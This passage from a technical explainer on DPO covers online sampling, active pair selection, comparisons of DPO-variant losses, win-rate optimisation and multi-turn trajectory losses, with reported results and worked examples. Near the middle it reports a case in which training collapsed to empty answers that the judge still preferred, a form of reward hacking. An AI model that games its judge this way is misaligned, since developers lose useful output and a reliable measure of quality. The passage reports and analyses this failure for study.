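3. Select some pairs of these responses.
4. Have a judge, either a reward model or a general language model, mark the better response in each pair.
5. Update the policy on the new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

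Their runs had 625 training steps and kept the reference model frozen throughout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a variant that scores every response with a reward model and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which the policy trains fully on each new dataset and then becomes the reference model for the next round, so β penalises only the change since the last round.

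| Step | What it can mend | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the current policy | Stale pairs, and bad responses that the stored pairs never covered | Good responses that the policy almost never writes, and samples that are nearly alike |
| Judging the samples | Missing labels for what the model now writes | The judge's cost and mistakes |
| Updating with the DPO loss | Nothing new | One label per pair, and likelihood displacement |
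| Repeating | Bad habits that appear during training | Answers that please the judge but are useless |

As the displacement example showed, the DPO loss does not depend on how much probability the policy gives to responses absent from the data. Kim and colleagues show that this holds even for a policy that minimises the loss. Fresh samples can expose such responses. Suppose a policy writes a poor response, C, 60% of the time. If it writes two new responses, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them is C. The judge can then mark C as worse, and DPO lowers its probability. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) makes the same argument for on-policy data.

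Fresh samples help much less when the model rarely writes good responses. If a good response has a probability of one in a thousand, eight samples will include it only 0.8% of the time. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) summarises theory in which performance guarantees for ordinary DPO need data that cover all the responses a policy might produce, while those for online RLHF need only local coverage.

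A confident model also writes similar samples, like the pairs of refusals that caused displacement. The simplest way to use a model's own pairs is supervised training on the winners, and Zhang and Ranganath prove how much this can achieve. Ideally, the trained model's win rate over the original is 50% plus twice the variance in the original responses' chances of winning. If those chances have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the win rate is 58%, but if the standard deviation is 5 points, it is 50.5%.

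Fresh samples also don't add human judgements. A reward model trained on 300 pairs can label a million new ones, but it will repeat its mistakes. Online training also gives up an advantage of DPO that *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out. The DPO loss doesn't depend on how the responses were generated, so developers can reuse responses from other models.

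Theory alone does not show whether online DPO is worth the extra effort. Shi and colleagues construct one case in which it beats both RLHF and ordinary DPO, but in their three-response example it does no better than ordinary DPO.

### How the choice of samples affects training

Kim and colleagues derive how one training step changes a response's log-probability. The change is proportional to how often the response appears in the data, multiplied by the difference between the share of comparisons it actually wins and the share that the model's implicit rewards predict. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons gains probability if the model predicts 50% and loses it if the model predicts 80%. Good responses therefore get a stronger push if they appear more often.

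The formula leaves out how training on one response affects others. When the researchers trained a language model on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became more probable, while the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. Training on many pairs at once caused likelihood displacement, which they attribute partly to such similarities.

To study repeated rounds without this complication, they use a model in which the correct response to each prompt is a number. The policy is a normal distribution, and the reward falls with the squared distance from the correct number. If each round is trained perfectly, the share of the original error that remains after t rounds is:

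β / (β + 2tσ²)

Here σ² is the initial variance of the policy's responses. With β = 0.1 and a variance of 1, 4.8% of the error remains after one round and 0.5% after ten. With a variance of 0.01, 83% remains after one round and 33% after ten. A policy that starts with a narrow distribution centred on the wrong response learns slowly, because the KL penalty for a given shift is larger when the distribution is narrow.

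The researchers also analyse pairs that compare the best of several samples with an ordinary sample. These pairs strengthen the training signal most clearly when the policy is still far from the correct answer.

They found modest gains in their experiment on a language model, the Tülu 3 8B checkpoint described earlier. They first trained this checkpoint with DPO on UltraFeedback. For a second model, they replaced the preferred responses with the starting checkpoint's own best samples, as scored by a reward model. They then trained that second model for another round, choosing the preferred responses from its own samples.

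| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One round with new preferred responses, against the original data | 52.7% |
| Two rounds, against one round | 52.1% |
| Two rounds, against the original data | 58.6% |

The last figure is higher than the 54.8% that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the other two. The second-round model also had more training than the one it was compared with, so its lead may not come entirely from better samples.

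### When only the rejected responses are fresh

Some developers keep high-quality preferred responses from people or a stronger model and sample only the rejected ones from the current policy. Pan and colleagues show that this approach comes close to supervised training on the preferred responses.

When β is small, the weight w stays near one half for every pair, so the average update is roughly proportional to:

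average of ∇log π(y⁺|x) − average of ∇log π(y⁻|x)

If the rejected responses are random samples from the policy itself, the second average is zero, because probabilities always add up to one. For example, if a policy with one parameter gives response A a probability of 70% and response B 30%, raising the parameter might change their log-probabilities at rates of +0.3 and −0.7. The average over the policy's own samples is then 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. This leaves the gradient for imitating the preferred responses, plus a small pull towards the reference model.

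Pan and colleagues tested this prediction on the same Tülu 3 checkpoint. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, including the best result with stored pairs from the experiments described earlier.

| Training | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the preferred responses | 18.7% | 35.8% |
| DPO with fresh rejected responses | 19.0% | 37.6% |
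| DPO with stored rejected responses | 20.9% | 36.5% |

The first two methods were also within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy on school mathematics. So fresh rejected responses add little if the preferred ones never change.

The cancellation does not occur when the policy writes both responses and a judge picks the winner, because the losers are no longer a random sample. To the same approximation, the update then follows the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself.

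A small amount of fresh data can still help. When Pan and colleagues mixed 10% on-policy data into UltraFeedback pairs with good preferred responses, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor preferred responses, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Using 20% instead of 10% brought no further gain in either case.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Active learning aims to reduce the money or computing time spent on labels by labelling only the most informative pairs. Oh and colleagues compared it with choosing pairs at random. Their method first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs from these with the largest difference in implicit reward.

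They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one specialised in safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. Both selection methods had the same labelling budget, and every result is an average over three random seeds.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. The table shows six of them. Win rates are against the model before online DPO, and the capability change is in percentage points of accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

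| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Capability change, random | Capability change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 51.6% | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
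| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Active selection also took 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training against 9.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's own samples are already so informative that selecting among them adds little. The selection rule may be another reason. With a margin of 3, a pair has a weight of 0.05 in the DPO update if the judge agrees with the policy's implicit rewards, and 0.95 if it disagrees. If the implicit rewards are usually right, the rule mostly picks pairs that barely change the policy. The study tested only this one active method, so another might do better.

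The large capability losses in the last two rows come from runs that collapsed. In one harmlessness run with Gemma 2B and the Beaver judge, answers averaged 206 characters at the start, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The judge still rated them above the original model's answers more than 70% of the time. Oh and colleagues see preventing such collapses as the main benefit of active selection. It prevented them on the harmlessness task, but some actively selected runs on instruction following also collapsed. Developers who run online DPO should therefore track benchmarks that the judge does not score.

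### A controlled comparison of eight losses

The other common remedy is to replace the loss. Papers that propose a new loss nearly always report that it beats DPO, but they use different starting models, data and settings. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight losses under the same conditions.

Within each experiment, the training runs for every loss started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same preference data, optimiser and batch size. The team tried at least six values of β for each loss and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

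Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine preference training with supervised fine-tuning in one stage and have no β. The researchers gave both a separate fine-tuning stage and added a β. In a preliminary test, separating the stages raised ORPO's AlpacaEval win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%, so ORPO's apparent disadvantage had come from the training pipeline around the loss.

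They then grouped the losses in two ways. One grouping was by how a loss scores a response, for instance relative to a reference model or by its odds (its probability divided by one minus that probability). This made no consistent difference. The other was by whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO or IPO, depends only on the gap between the two scores. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down separately, as ASFT does:

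ASFT loss = −log σ(preferred score) − log σ(−rejected score)

If the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, a pairwise logistic loss is 0.127 and the ASFT loss is 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss stays the same, but the ASFT loss drops to 0.63. Pointwise losses therefore also train the overall level of the scores for each prompt, even though that level doesn't indicate which response is better.

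The table shows the best result for each loss. Summaries were judged against reference summaries, and the mathematics column shows the average score on six benchmarks.

| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
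| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |

On AlpacaEval, the pairwise losses beat the pointwise losses by an average of 5.1 points with the 8B model but only 0.5 with the 3B model. They also beat every pointwise loss on Mistral 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues think the gap appears at intermediate difficulty, because the model has enough capacity on an easy task to learn both the ranking and the general level of the scores, while no loss works well on a very hard task. They reproduced this pattern with tiny neural networks, where the gap appeared only when some prompts had higher scores overall, and disappeared in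 larger networks.

The differences among the pairwise losses are small enough to be noise. ORPO beat DPO by 1.4 points on the 8B model, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8. When the researchers averaged the scores from each loss's three best settings instead of taking the single best, ORPO dropped from first to last of the four.

Cal-DPO's loss includes a term that pulls the preferred response's probability above its original value, which should directly counter likelihood displacement. Cal-DPO still scored 3.6 points below DPO on the 8B model. This fits the inference of Razin and colleagues that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following.

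### Judging claims that a new loss beats DPO

Tuning often matters more than the choice of loss. Adding and tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43 points, while the best and worst losses in the same comparison differed by only 5. The best β for DPO was 0.05 for summaries and, on AlpacaEval, 0.01 for the 3B model and 0.003 for the 8B model. A paper that runs DPO only at the usual β of 0.1 may be comparing its new loss with a badly tuned baseline.

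Good settings do not carry over reliably either. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) ran a dense grid of settings on models of several sizes and concluded that developers need to tune DPO for each model, dataset and goal. The settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those with the best benchmark scores.

A second controlled study, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), found no DPO variant that was significantly better than DPO. ORPO came closest, with 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. That difference (p = 0.013) would be significant in a single test, but not after correction for the number of variants tested. The study estimates the effect of the loss at about 1 point, compared with about 10 for the type of training and 50 for model size. However, ORPO's 4-point lead narrowly missed the stricter threshold, so the result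 does not prove that the two losses are equal.

These results are a reason to be cautious about small gains, such as FocalPO's 1.5 and 2.3 points on AlpacaEval. A reported gain is more convincing if the researchers tuned DPO as thoroughly as their own method, started both from the same checkpoint and repeated the runs with several seeds. A new loss can also be useful even if it doesn't raise the peak score. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports better performance than existing methods, but its more practical benefit may be that it replaces SimPO's two settings with one that developers can calculate from the data.

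Neither comparison rules out that a specialised loss helps with a specific failure. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of stored pairs, so their results provide little evidence about training on a few hundred pairs or on pairs of near-identical refusals. They also warn that their conclusions may not extend to online training.

### Optimising the win rate directly

If the goal is a high win rate, one could train on it directly. The policy writes an answer, a judge estimates the chance that it beats a comparison model's answer, and reinforcement learning makes answers that are likely to win more probable. Zhang and Ranganath call this win-rate optimisation and show that RLHF is one form of it if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In win-rate optimisation, apart from any KL penalty, a better value of the objective always means a better win rate.

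Online DPO lacks this property. Suppose there are two possible responses, one good and one bad, and the judge prefers the good one 99% of the time. The reference model writes the good one 1% of the time, and β = 1. A policy that writes each response half the time has a 74% win rate against the reference model and an average online DPO loss of 0.375. A policy that always writes the good one has a 98.5% win rate, but its loss rises to 0.693 because the two responses in every pair are identical.

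In practice, win-rate optimisation often fell short of this theoretical advantage. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B with PPO on two dialogue datasets. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, how the objective weighted the judge's preference probabilities, and the model that estimated those probabilities. In 19 of the 72 settings, the trained model lost to its starting checkpoint more often than it won.

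Better information about the preferences did not help in one test. Replacing RLHF's learned reward model with the same judge that later measured the win rate made results worse at every strength of the KL penalty on both datasets. With β = 0.1, the win rate fell from 69.4% to 50.3% on the Anthropic dialogues and from 66.7% to 53.7% on the other dataset. One possible reason is noise, since this version compared each answer with a single random answer from the original model, while the RLHF version scored each answer on its own.

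Runs that optimised their own objective better, as measured by training loss, tended to have higher win rates, whereas neither β nor the choice of objective had a clear effect. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that RLHF is better in theory than DPO, and DPO better than supervised training on preferred responses, but that the order reverses for ease of optimisation. They recommend running win-rate optimisation with several random seeds, because one poor run may be due to failed optimisation rather than a bad objective. Their experiments used one small, older model and one reinforcement-learning algorithm, so a team with more experience of reinforcement learning may get much closer to RLHF's theoretical advantage.

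## Why is a preference over a whole conversation hard for DPO?

The preferences discussed so far compare two replies to the same prompt. People also judge whole conversations, for instance which of two support chats solved the problem better. Such a judgment covers several of the model's messages, with the user's messages in between. Developers can adapt the DPO loss to whole conversations by summing its log-probability terms over the model's messages. But this adapted loss gives every message the same credit or blame, and when users are unpredictable it no longer follows from the RLHF objective.

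### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

Some "multi-turn" preference pairs are ordinary pairs in which the prompt is the conversation so far and the two responses are alternative next messages. The Anthropic dialogues have this form. Both responses have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels and DPO works as usual.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *AIR* whether longer conversations work better as prompts than single questions. They trained the Tülu 3 8B checkpoint with ordinary DPO on 30,000 pairs, using one kind of prompt or the other. The longer prompts raised the MT-Bench score for follow-up questions by 0.7, which the researchers call marginal, and did not help on single-turn benchmarks.

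In one of their example prompts, the assistant has already answered two questions about marketing with a remark about fresh lemon juice, and the model must now answer a third. DPO would compare two answers to the third question, but it would not make the lemon juice replies any less likely, because they are part of the prompt. The follow-up questions on MT-Bench are also fixed in advance, so the experiment neither trained nor tested the ability to steer a conversation.

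A conversation-level preference compares two complete conversations that start from the same user message and may then diverge. The judge picks the better conversation overall but doesn't identify which messages made it better.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

The usual formal model of a conversation is a Markov decision process, which describes a series of choices whose results are partly outside the chooser's control. At turn t, the state sₜ is everything said so far. The language model sends a message aₜ with probability π(aₜ|sₜ), and the user replies. The next state, sₜ₊₁, is the conversation with both messages added. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses a Markov decision process with a judge who sees only the finished conversations.

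The probability of a conversation is the product of the model's probabilities for its own messages and the user's probabilities for the replies. Nobody knows the user's probabilities, but DPO only needs the ratio between the policy and the reference model. Given the same conversation so far, the user is equally likely to give a particular reply whichever model wrote the messages. The user's probabilities therefore cancel, leaving a sum over the model's own turns:

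loss = −log σ( β Σ log(π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) / π₀(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺)) − β Σ log(π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻) / π₀(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻)) )

The first sum is over the model's messages in the preferred conversation, and the second is over its messages in the rejected one. This is the naive trajectory loss. A trajectory is the complete record of states and messages.

Developers have to leave the user's tokens out of the sums in their code. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* that some earlier work treated messages from outside as text the model wrote. Training would then also make a user's "Thanks, that worked!" more probable, which doesn't make the model more helpful. *DynSess* (2026), which trains role-playing models with a simulated user, excludes the simulated user's tokens for this reason.

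### One verdict for every message

Suppose a user's laptop will not start. Two conversations share the assistant's first turn and the user's reply, then diverge. The judge prefers the one in which the laptop ends up working.

| Turn | Preferred conversation | Rejected conversation | Direct effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether the charging light is on | The same question | None |
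| 2 | Suggests holding down the power button, which works | Recommends a new battery, which does not help | Raises the first message, lowers the second |
| 3 | Wrongly promises that the fault cannot return | Correctly explains how to rescue the files | Raises the first message, lowers the second |

The messages at turn 1 have the same wording and context, so their log-ratios and gradients cancel exactly. Training favours the right message at turn 2, but at turn 3 it makes a false promise more likely and good advice less likely.

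All four later messages have the same weight, βw, in the gradient. The loss also depends only on the totals, so the same margin can come entirely from turn 2, entirely from turn 3, or from any mixture of the two. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes this form of DPO as stable but its supervision as coarse.

Credit assignment means working out which messages made one conversation preferred over the other. More data helps, because good messages appear more often in preferred conversations than in rejected ones, and the effects of other messages that happen to appear alongside them tend to average out. But this can take many more comparisons.

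Long conversations make a small dataset effectively smaller, because variation in the other messages obscures the effect of any one message. Suppose a good message adds one unit of reward. If two conversations are otherwise equally good, the one with that message wins 73% of the time. If each conversation also contains two other messages from the model, whose rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the conversation with the good message wins only about 65% of the time. With nine other messages, it wins about 59% of the time. Distinguishing a 65% win rate from 50% takes about 2.4 times as many comparisons as distinguishing 73% from 50% with the same confidence, and a 59% win rate takes about 7 times as many.

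Some evidence suggests that DPO can assign credit to individual tokens from a single verdict on a whole response. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B to summarise forum posts, with training data that contained only verdicts on whole summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and turned the entry-level position into a management one. When they calculated the implicit reward of each token, the wrong salary and the wrong position stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values.

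The researchers present this as an early, qualitative sign. The task is also easier than judging a conversation, because the post itself shows that the salary is wrong. In a conversation, whether a question at turn 1 was worth asking may depend on what the user says at turn 2.

Credit assignment is also difficult in reinforcement learning, so the problem is not specific to DPO. *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the difficulty of using PPO for sales and service dialogues, where success becomes visible only at the end. Training could settle on fluent messages that neglected the required procedure. The user's unpredictability, however, causes a problem that is specific to DPO.

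### How unpredictable replies break the derivation

DPO's original derivation solves for the reward of one response. Doing the same for a conversation requires two quantities that look ahead:

- V(s) is the value of a conversation that has reached state s. It is the best average result the model can still achieve from there, counting the final reward minus the KL penalty for the remaining turns.
- Q(s, a) is the value just after the model sends message a, before the user replies. It is the average of V over the user's possible replies, or simply the final reward if the conversation ends there.

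The ideal policy has the same form as before, with Q in place of the reward:

π\*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s), where β log Z(s) = V(s)

Taking logarithms shows that the implicit reward of each message is Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ). Now add these up over the conversation. The last Q is the final reward, and the first V is the value at the start. In between, each Q(sₜ, aₜ) pairs up with the following V(sₜ₊₁). Their difference is the luck in the user's reply, meaning how much better or worse it turned out than the average reply to that message. The result is:

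sum of implicit rewards = final reward − V(s₁) − total luck

Xiong and colleagues derive the same three terms. Two conversations that begin with the same user message have the same V(s₁), so that term cancels. The naive loss also omits the luck term, even though it does not cancel.

As an example of what can go wrong, suppose a seller chooses between a high price and a modest one. At the high price, the buyer agrees 25% of the time, which gives a reward of 6, and otherwise leaves, which gives 0. At the modest price, the buyer always agrees, which gives a reward of 1. The high price has the higher average reward, 1.5 compared with 1. Let β = 1, and let the reference model choose each price half the time.

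| Conversation | Final reward | V(s₁) | Luck | Ideal implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High price, buyer agrees | 6 | 1.28 | +4.5 | 0.22 |
| High price, buyer leaves | 0 | 1.28 | −1.5 | 0.22 |
| Modest price, buyer agrees | 1 | 1.28 | 0 | −0.28 |

The high price has the same ideal implicit reward whatever the buyer does, because the seller makes the same decision in both cases. Under the resulting policy, the seller asks for the high price 62% of the time.

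If verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, a high-price conversation beats a modest-price one 99.3% of the time when the buyer agrees and 26.9% of the time when the buyer leaves, or 45% of the time overall. The policy controls only the seller's message, so DPO with the naive loss can only fit this average, and the trained policy asks for the high price 45% of the time. It therefore favours the modest price even though the high price has the higher average reward, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

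RLHF does not have this problem, because its reward model also takes the buyer's reply as input. It can learn the rewards 6, 0 and 1, and reinforcement learning then averages over what buyers do. DPO and RLHF give the same result when data and model capacity are unlimited, but this equivalence therefore does not extend to conversations with unpredictable users. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. A developer who cares only about the win rate would prefer DPO's result here, since the modest price wins 55% of comparisons.

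In longer conversations, luck can also distort the training of later messages. Whatever the model writes after a lucky reply is more likely to end up in a preferred conversation, so training pushes its probability up even if it contributed nothing to the outcome.

Xiong and colleagues show that, with at least 90% probability, the total luck is at most four times the square root of the sum of the variances of each reply's luck. For two replies whose luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 each, the limit is 2.8 units of reward. The limit is loose, but it grows with the length of the conversation and with how unpredictable the user is.

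The luck is zero if the model's message fully determines the reply. Xiong and colleagues studied models that solve mathematical problems by writing code and reading its output. The same code gives the same output every time, so the naive loss is exact there. For chats with a human or another language model, they call the naive loss biased and say it cannot lead to the optimal policy. To correct this, they suggest training a second network to estimate the values and then including the luck in the margin. They acknowledge that this blurs the line between DPO and reinforcement learning.

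### When judges look past luck

The naive loss would be correct if judges graded the model's decisions instead of the outcomes. In the example, such a judge would give the seller equal credit for asking the high price whether or not the buyer agreed. The judge's preference would then depend on the sum of Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ), which equals the sum of the ideal implicit rewards. This is called the regret model of preferences because it measures how far each decision falls short of the best one.

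*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with unlimited preferences from such judges, a loss based on summed log-probabilities finds the optimal policy in any Markov decision process, even one with random transitions. The basic loss has no reference model, but according to the paper it extends easily to a KL penalty.

To see why people might judge this way, imagine two attempts that both fail to reach a goal, but one moves towards it and the other moves away. Both earn a reward of zero, yet most people would prefer the attempt that moved closer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the regret model described people's choices better than the sum of rewards did. The test used a simple grid world, so it is weak evidence about conversations.

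Results with human labels also depend on how the labeller makes decisions. Hejna and colleagues trained simulated robots on 100 or 500 human preferences. On one dataset, their method scored 109, against 89 and 87 for two methods that learn a reward first. On another, it scored 48, against 72 and 77. They suspect the labels in the second dataset did not follow the regret model, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

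For conversations, the instructions to the judge probably matter a great deal. A judge told to assess whether the model handled a customer well can make allowances for an unreasonable customer, which isn't possible when the label records only whether the customer bought something.

### Does the normalising constant cancel?

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that DPO also has difficulty with tasks of several turns because the normalising constant Z depends on the current state and so no longer cancels. In the laptop example, the two messages at turn 3 follow different conversations, so each has its own Z.

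This is largely the luck problem in another form. Since β log Z(s) equals V(s), each state's constant is also part of the Q of the message before it. The two cancel if the reply to that message was certain; otherwise, the luck remains. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show this cancellation for single tokens. The text after a new token is always the old text plus that token, so every constant except the first drops out. The claim by Shi, Yuan and colleagues is therefore right for chats with people but too strong for tools with predictable output.

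The starting constant cancels only if both conversations begin the same way. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that with a single response instead of a pair, this constant does not cancel and has to be learned. The same applies if a developer pairs two conversations from a company's records that opened with different requests. The difference in V(s₁) then affects which conversation is preferred, so a model's messages can look good because the request was easy.

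To get rid of the state-dependent constants, Shi, Yuan and colleagues changed the penalty. It now compares how often each policy reaches a given state and sends a given message there, rather than the policies' message probabilities in each state. This gives one constant Z for all states, but each turn adds β log Z to the total, so the constants cancel only if both conversations have the same number of turns.

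The effect could be large. If β log Z is 0.5 at each turn and one conversation has three more turns than the other, the difference is 1.5. Leaving it out would mean treating an 82% preference as an even one. Shi, Yuan and colleagues remove the term by normalising for length. *SDPO* (2025) criticises this step for lacking a rigorous proof. Shi and colleagues themselves call their loss a good approximation and say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general when the environment is unpredictable.

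However, the length term comes from the changed penalty. It does not appear in the derivation with V and Q, where a finished conversation has no further value. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues allow the two sequences to have different lengths from the start.

Length can still cause problems in practice. A failed conversation may run longer than a successful one, so its gradient sums over more tokens. A larger gradient for the rejected conversation is one of the conditions for likelihood displacement, so the model could also become less likely to write the messages in the preferred conversation.

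DPO trained on complete trajectories may also fail to generalise to longer ones. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves policy documents step by step for medical insurance approvals. Its training episodes had 3 to 8 steps, but its test episodes had up to 20. Trajectory-level DPO did not extend to the longer episodes, so the researchers compared individual steps instead.

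### Why not judge each turn separately?

Credit assignment and luck are both easier to handle if each pair contains only one message from the model. The easiest way to arrange this is to train only on the last turn. If the two conversations are identical up to that point, this is ordinary DPO, but the earlier messages receive no training. If they differ before the last turn, the two last messages answer different prompts and their constants do not cancel. In the laptop example, training on the last turn alone would promote the false promise and ignore the suggestion that fixed the laptop.

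Another option is to ask a judge to choose between two possible next messages at every turn. However, a message's effects may appear only later. Lang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. A direct answer usually looks better than a clarifying question, but a judge cannot know which is better without seeing how the user replies and how the chatbot uses the reply. Similarly, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake on its own but be part of a good strategy.

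Suppose a correct answer gives 3 units of reward and asking a question first subtracts 0.5 because it delays the user. A direct answer is correct 40% of the time, for an average reward of 1.2. A model that asks and uses the reply could be correct 95% of the time, for an average of 2.35 after the penalty. A model that asks but ignores the reply averages only 0.7. Asking is therefore better than answering directly only if the model uses the reply more than about 30% of the time. The right preference label for the question depends on how well the model uses the reply, so it can change during training.

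A preference over the whole conversation reflects these effects. Lang and colleagues note that it is also more natural, since only the complete conversation shows whether the model reached its goal. To test how much this matters, they trained small language models to teach a topic to a simulated student. Some students, for example, preferred discussion and became anxious during lectures. The language model Gemini Ultra provided the preference labels.

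The researchers compared RLHF trained on judgements of whole conversations with RLHF trained on judgements of single messages, where the judge had to consider each message's likely effect on the rest of the conversation. The whole-conversation version won 54.8% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model and 82.0% with a 3-billion-parameter one. These runs used reinforcement learning on new conversations, so they are evidence that whole-conversation labels are useful, but they don't show whether DPO can learn from them.

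Lang and colleagues also tested a baseline that judged single messages by their actual consequences. They continued the conversation to the end after each of two candidate messages and had the judge compare the results. RLHF on whole conversations still won 59.2% of comparisons against this baseline, according to a smaller judge model. The researchers suggest two reasons. The continuations came from the model before training, so the labels became outdated as the model improved. Also, comparing two messages that follow the same history shows which is better at that point, but not whether a different approach from the beginning would have been better than both.

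## How has DPO been adapted to whole conversations?

Most researchers who keep DPO's pairwise loss for conversations have changed what it compares. Some compare complete trajectories, some compare a few turns around a mistake, and some combine units of several sizes. Much of this work trains agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many turns, such as by clicking through an online shop. The agent's actions and the environment's responses replace the model's and the user's messages.

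### Expert trajectories against failed attempts

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, used the naive trajectory loss unchanged. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), builds the pairs in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the agent on expert trajectories.
2. Let the agent attempt each training task once.
3. Pair each attempt with the expert's trajectory for the same task. The one with the higher score is preferred, and pairs with equal scores are dropped.
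4. Train on the pairs, then repeat from step 2 with the new agent.

ETO's rejected attempts are therefore mostly the agent's own failures. Pan and colleagues showed that DPO comes close to plain imitation of the preferred responses when the rejected ones are drawn at random from the policy. ETO's rejected attempts are not a random sample, so they can add information about what to avoid.

The tests used three simulated environments: WebShop, a shopping site; ScienceWorld, which has simple science experiments; and ALFWorld, which has household tasks. Expert trajectories averaged 4.9 turns in WebShop, 14.4 in ScienceWorld and 10.1 in ALFWorld. The table shows average scores out of 100 for Llama 2 7B Chat, using the unfamiliar task variations for ScienceWorld and ALFWorld.

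| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| The same, plus the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

ETO did best on all three benchmarks, but its performance began to fall after the third round on WebShop and ScienceWorld. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and later rounds left the agent worse than it was before ETO. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the tasks and expert trajectories stayed the same in every round.

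ETO also needs to start from a competent model. Without the supervised stage, it lowered the WebShop score from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning on the agent's own successes raised the score to 48.4, and ETO then raised it to 51.2.

Song and colleagues also tried comparing single actions. They followed the expert up to some turn, let the agent choose the next action, and judged that action by the final score. With the same settings as ETO, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a higher β raised it to 62.8, still no better than supervised fine-tuning. They suspect that the final score was too inaccurate a measure of one action's quality. Comparing whole trajectories avoids the need to estimate the quality of each action, but ETO then treats the failed attempt as wrong from its first action, even if the agent made its first mistake much later.

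### Giving early turns more weight

Direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), from Shi, Yuan and colleagues, uses similar pairs but weights the turns differently. The weights follow from the changed penalty described in the previous section. How often a policy reaches a given state depends on every action so far, so the first action affects the score of every turn, and the last action affects only one. After normalisation for length, the loss is:

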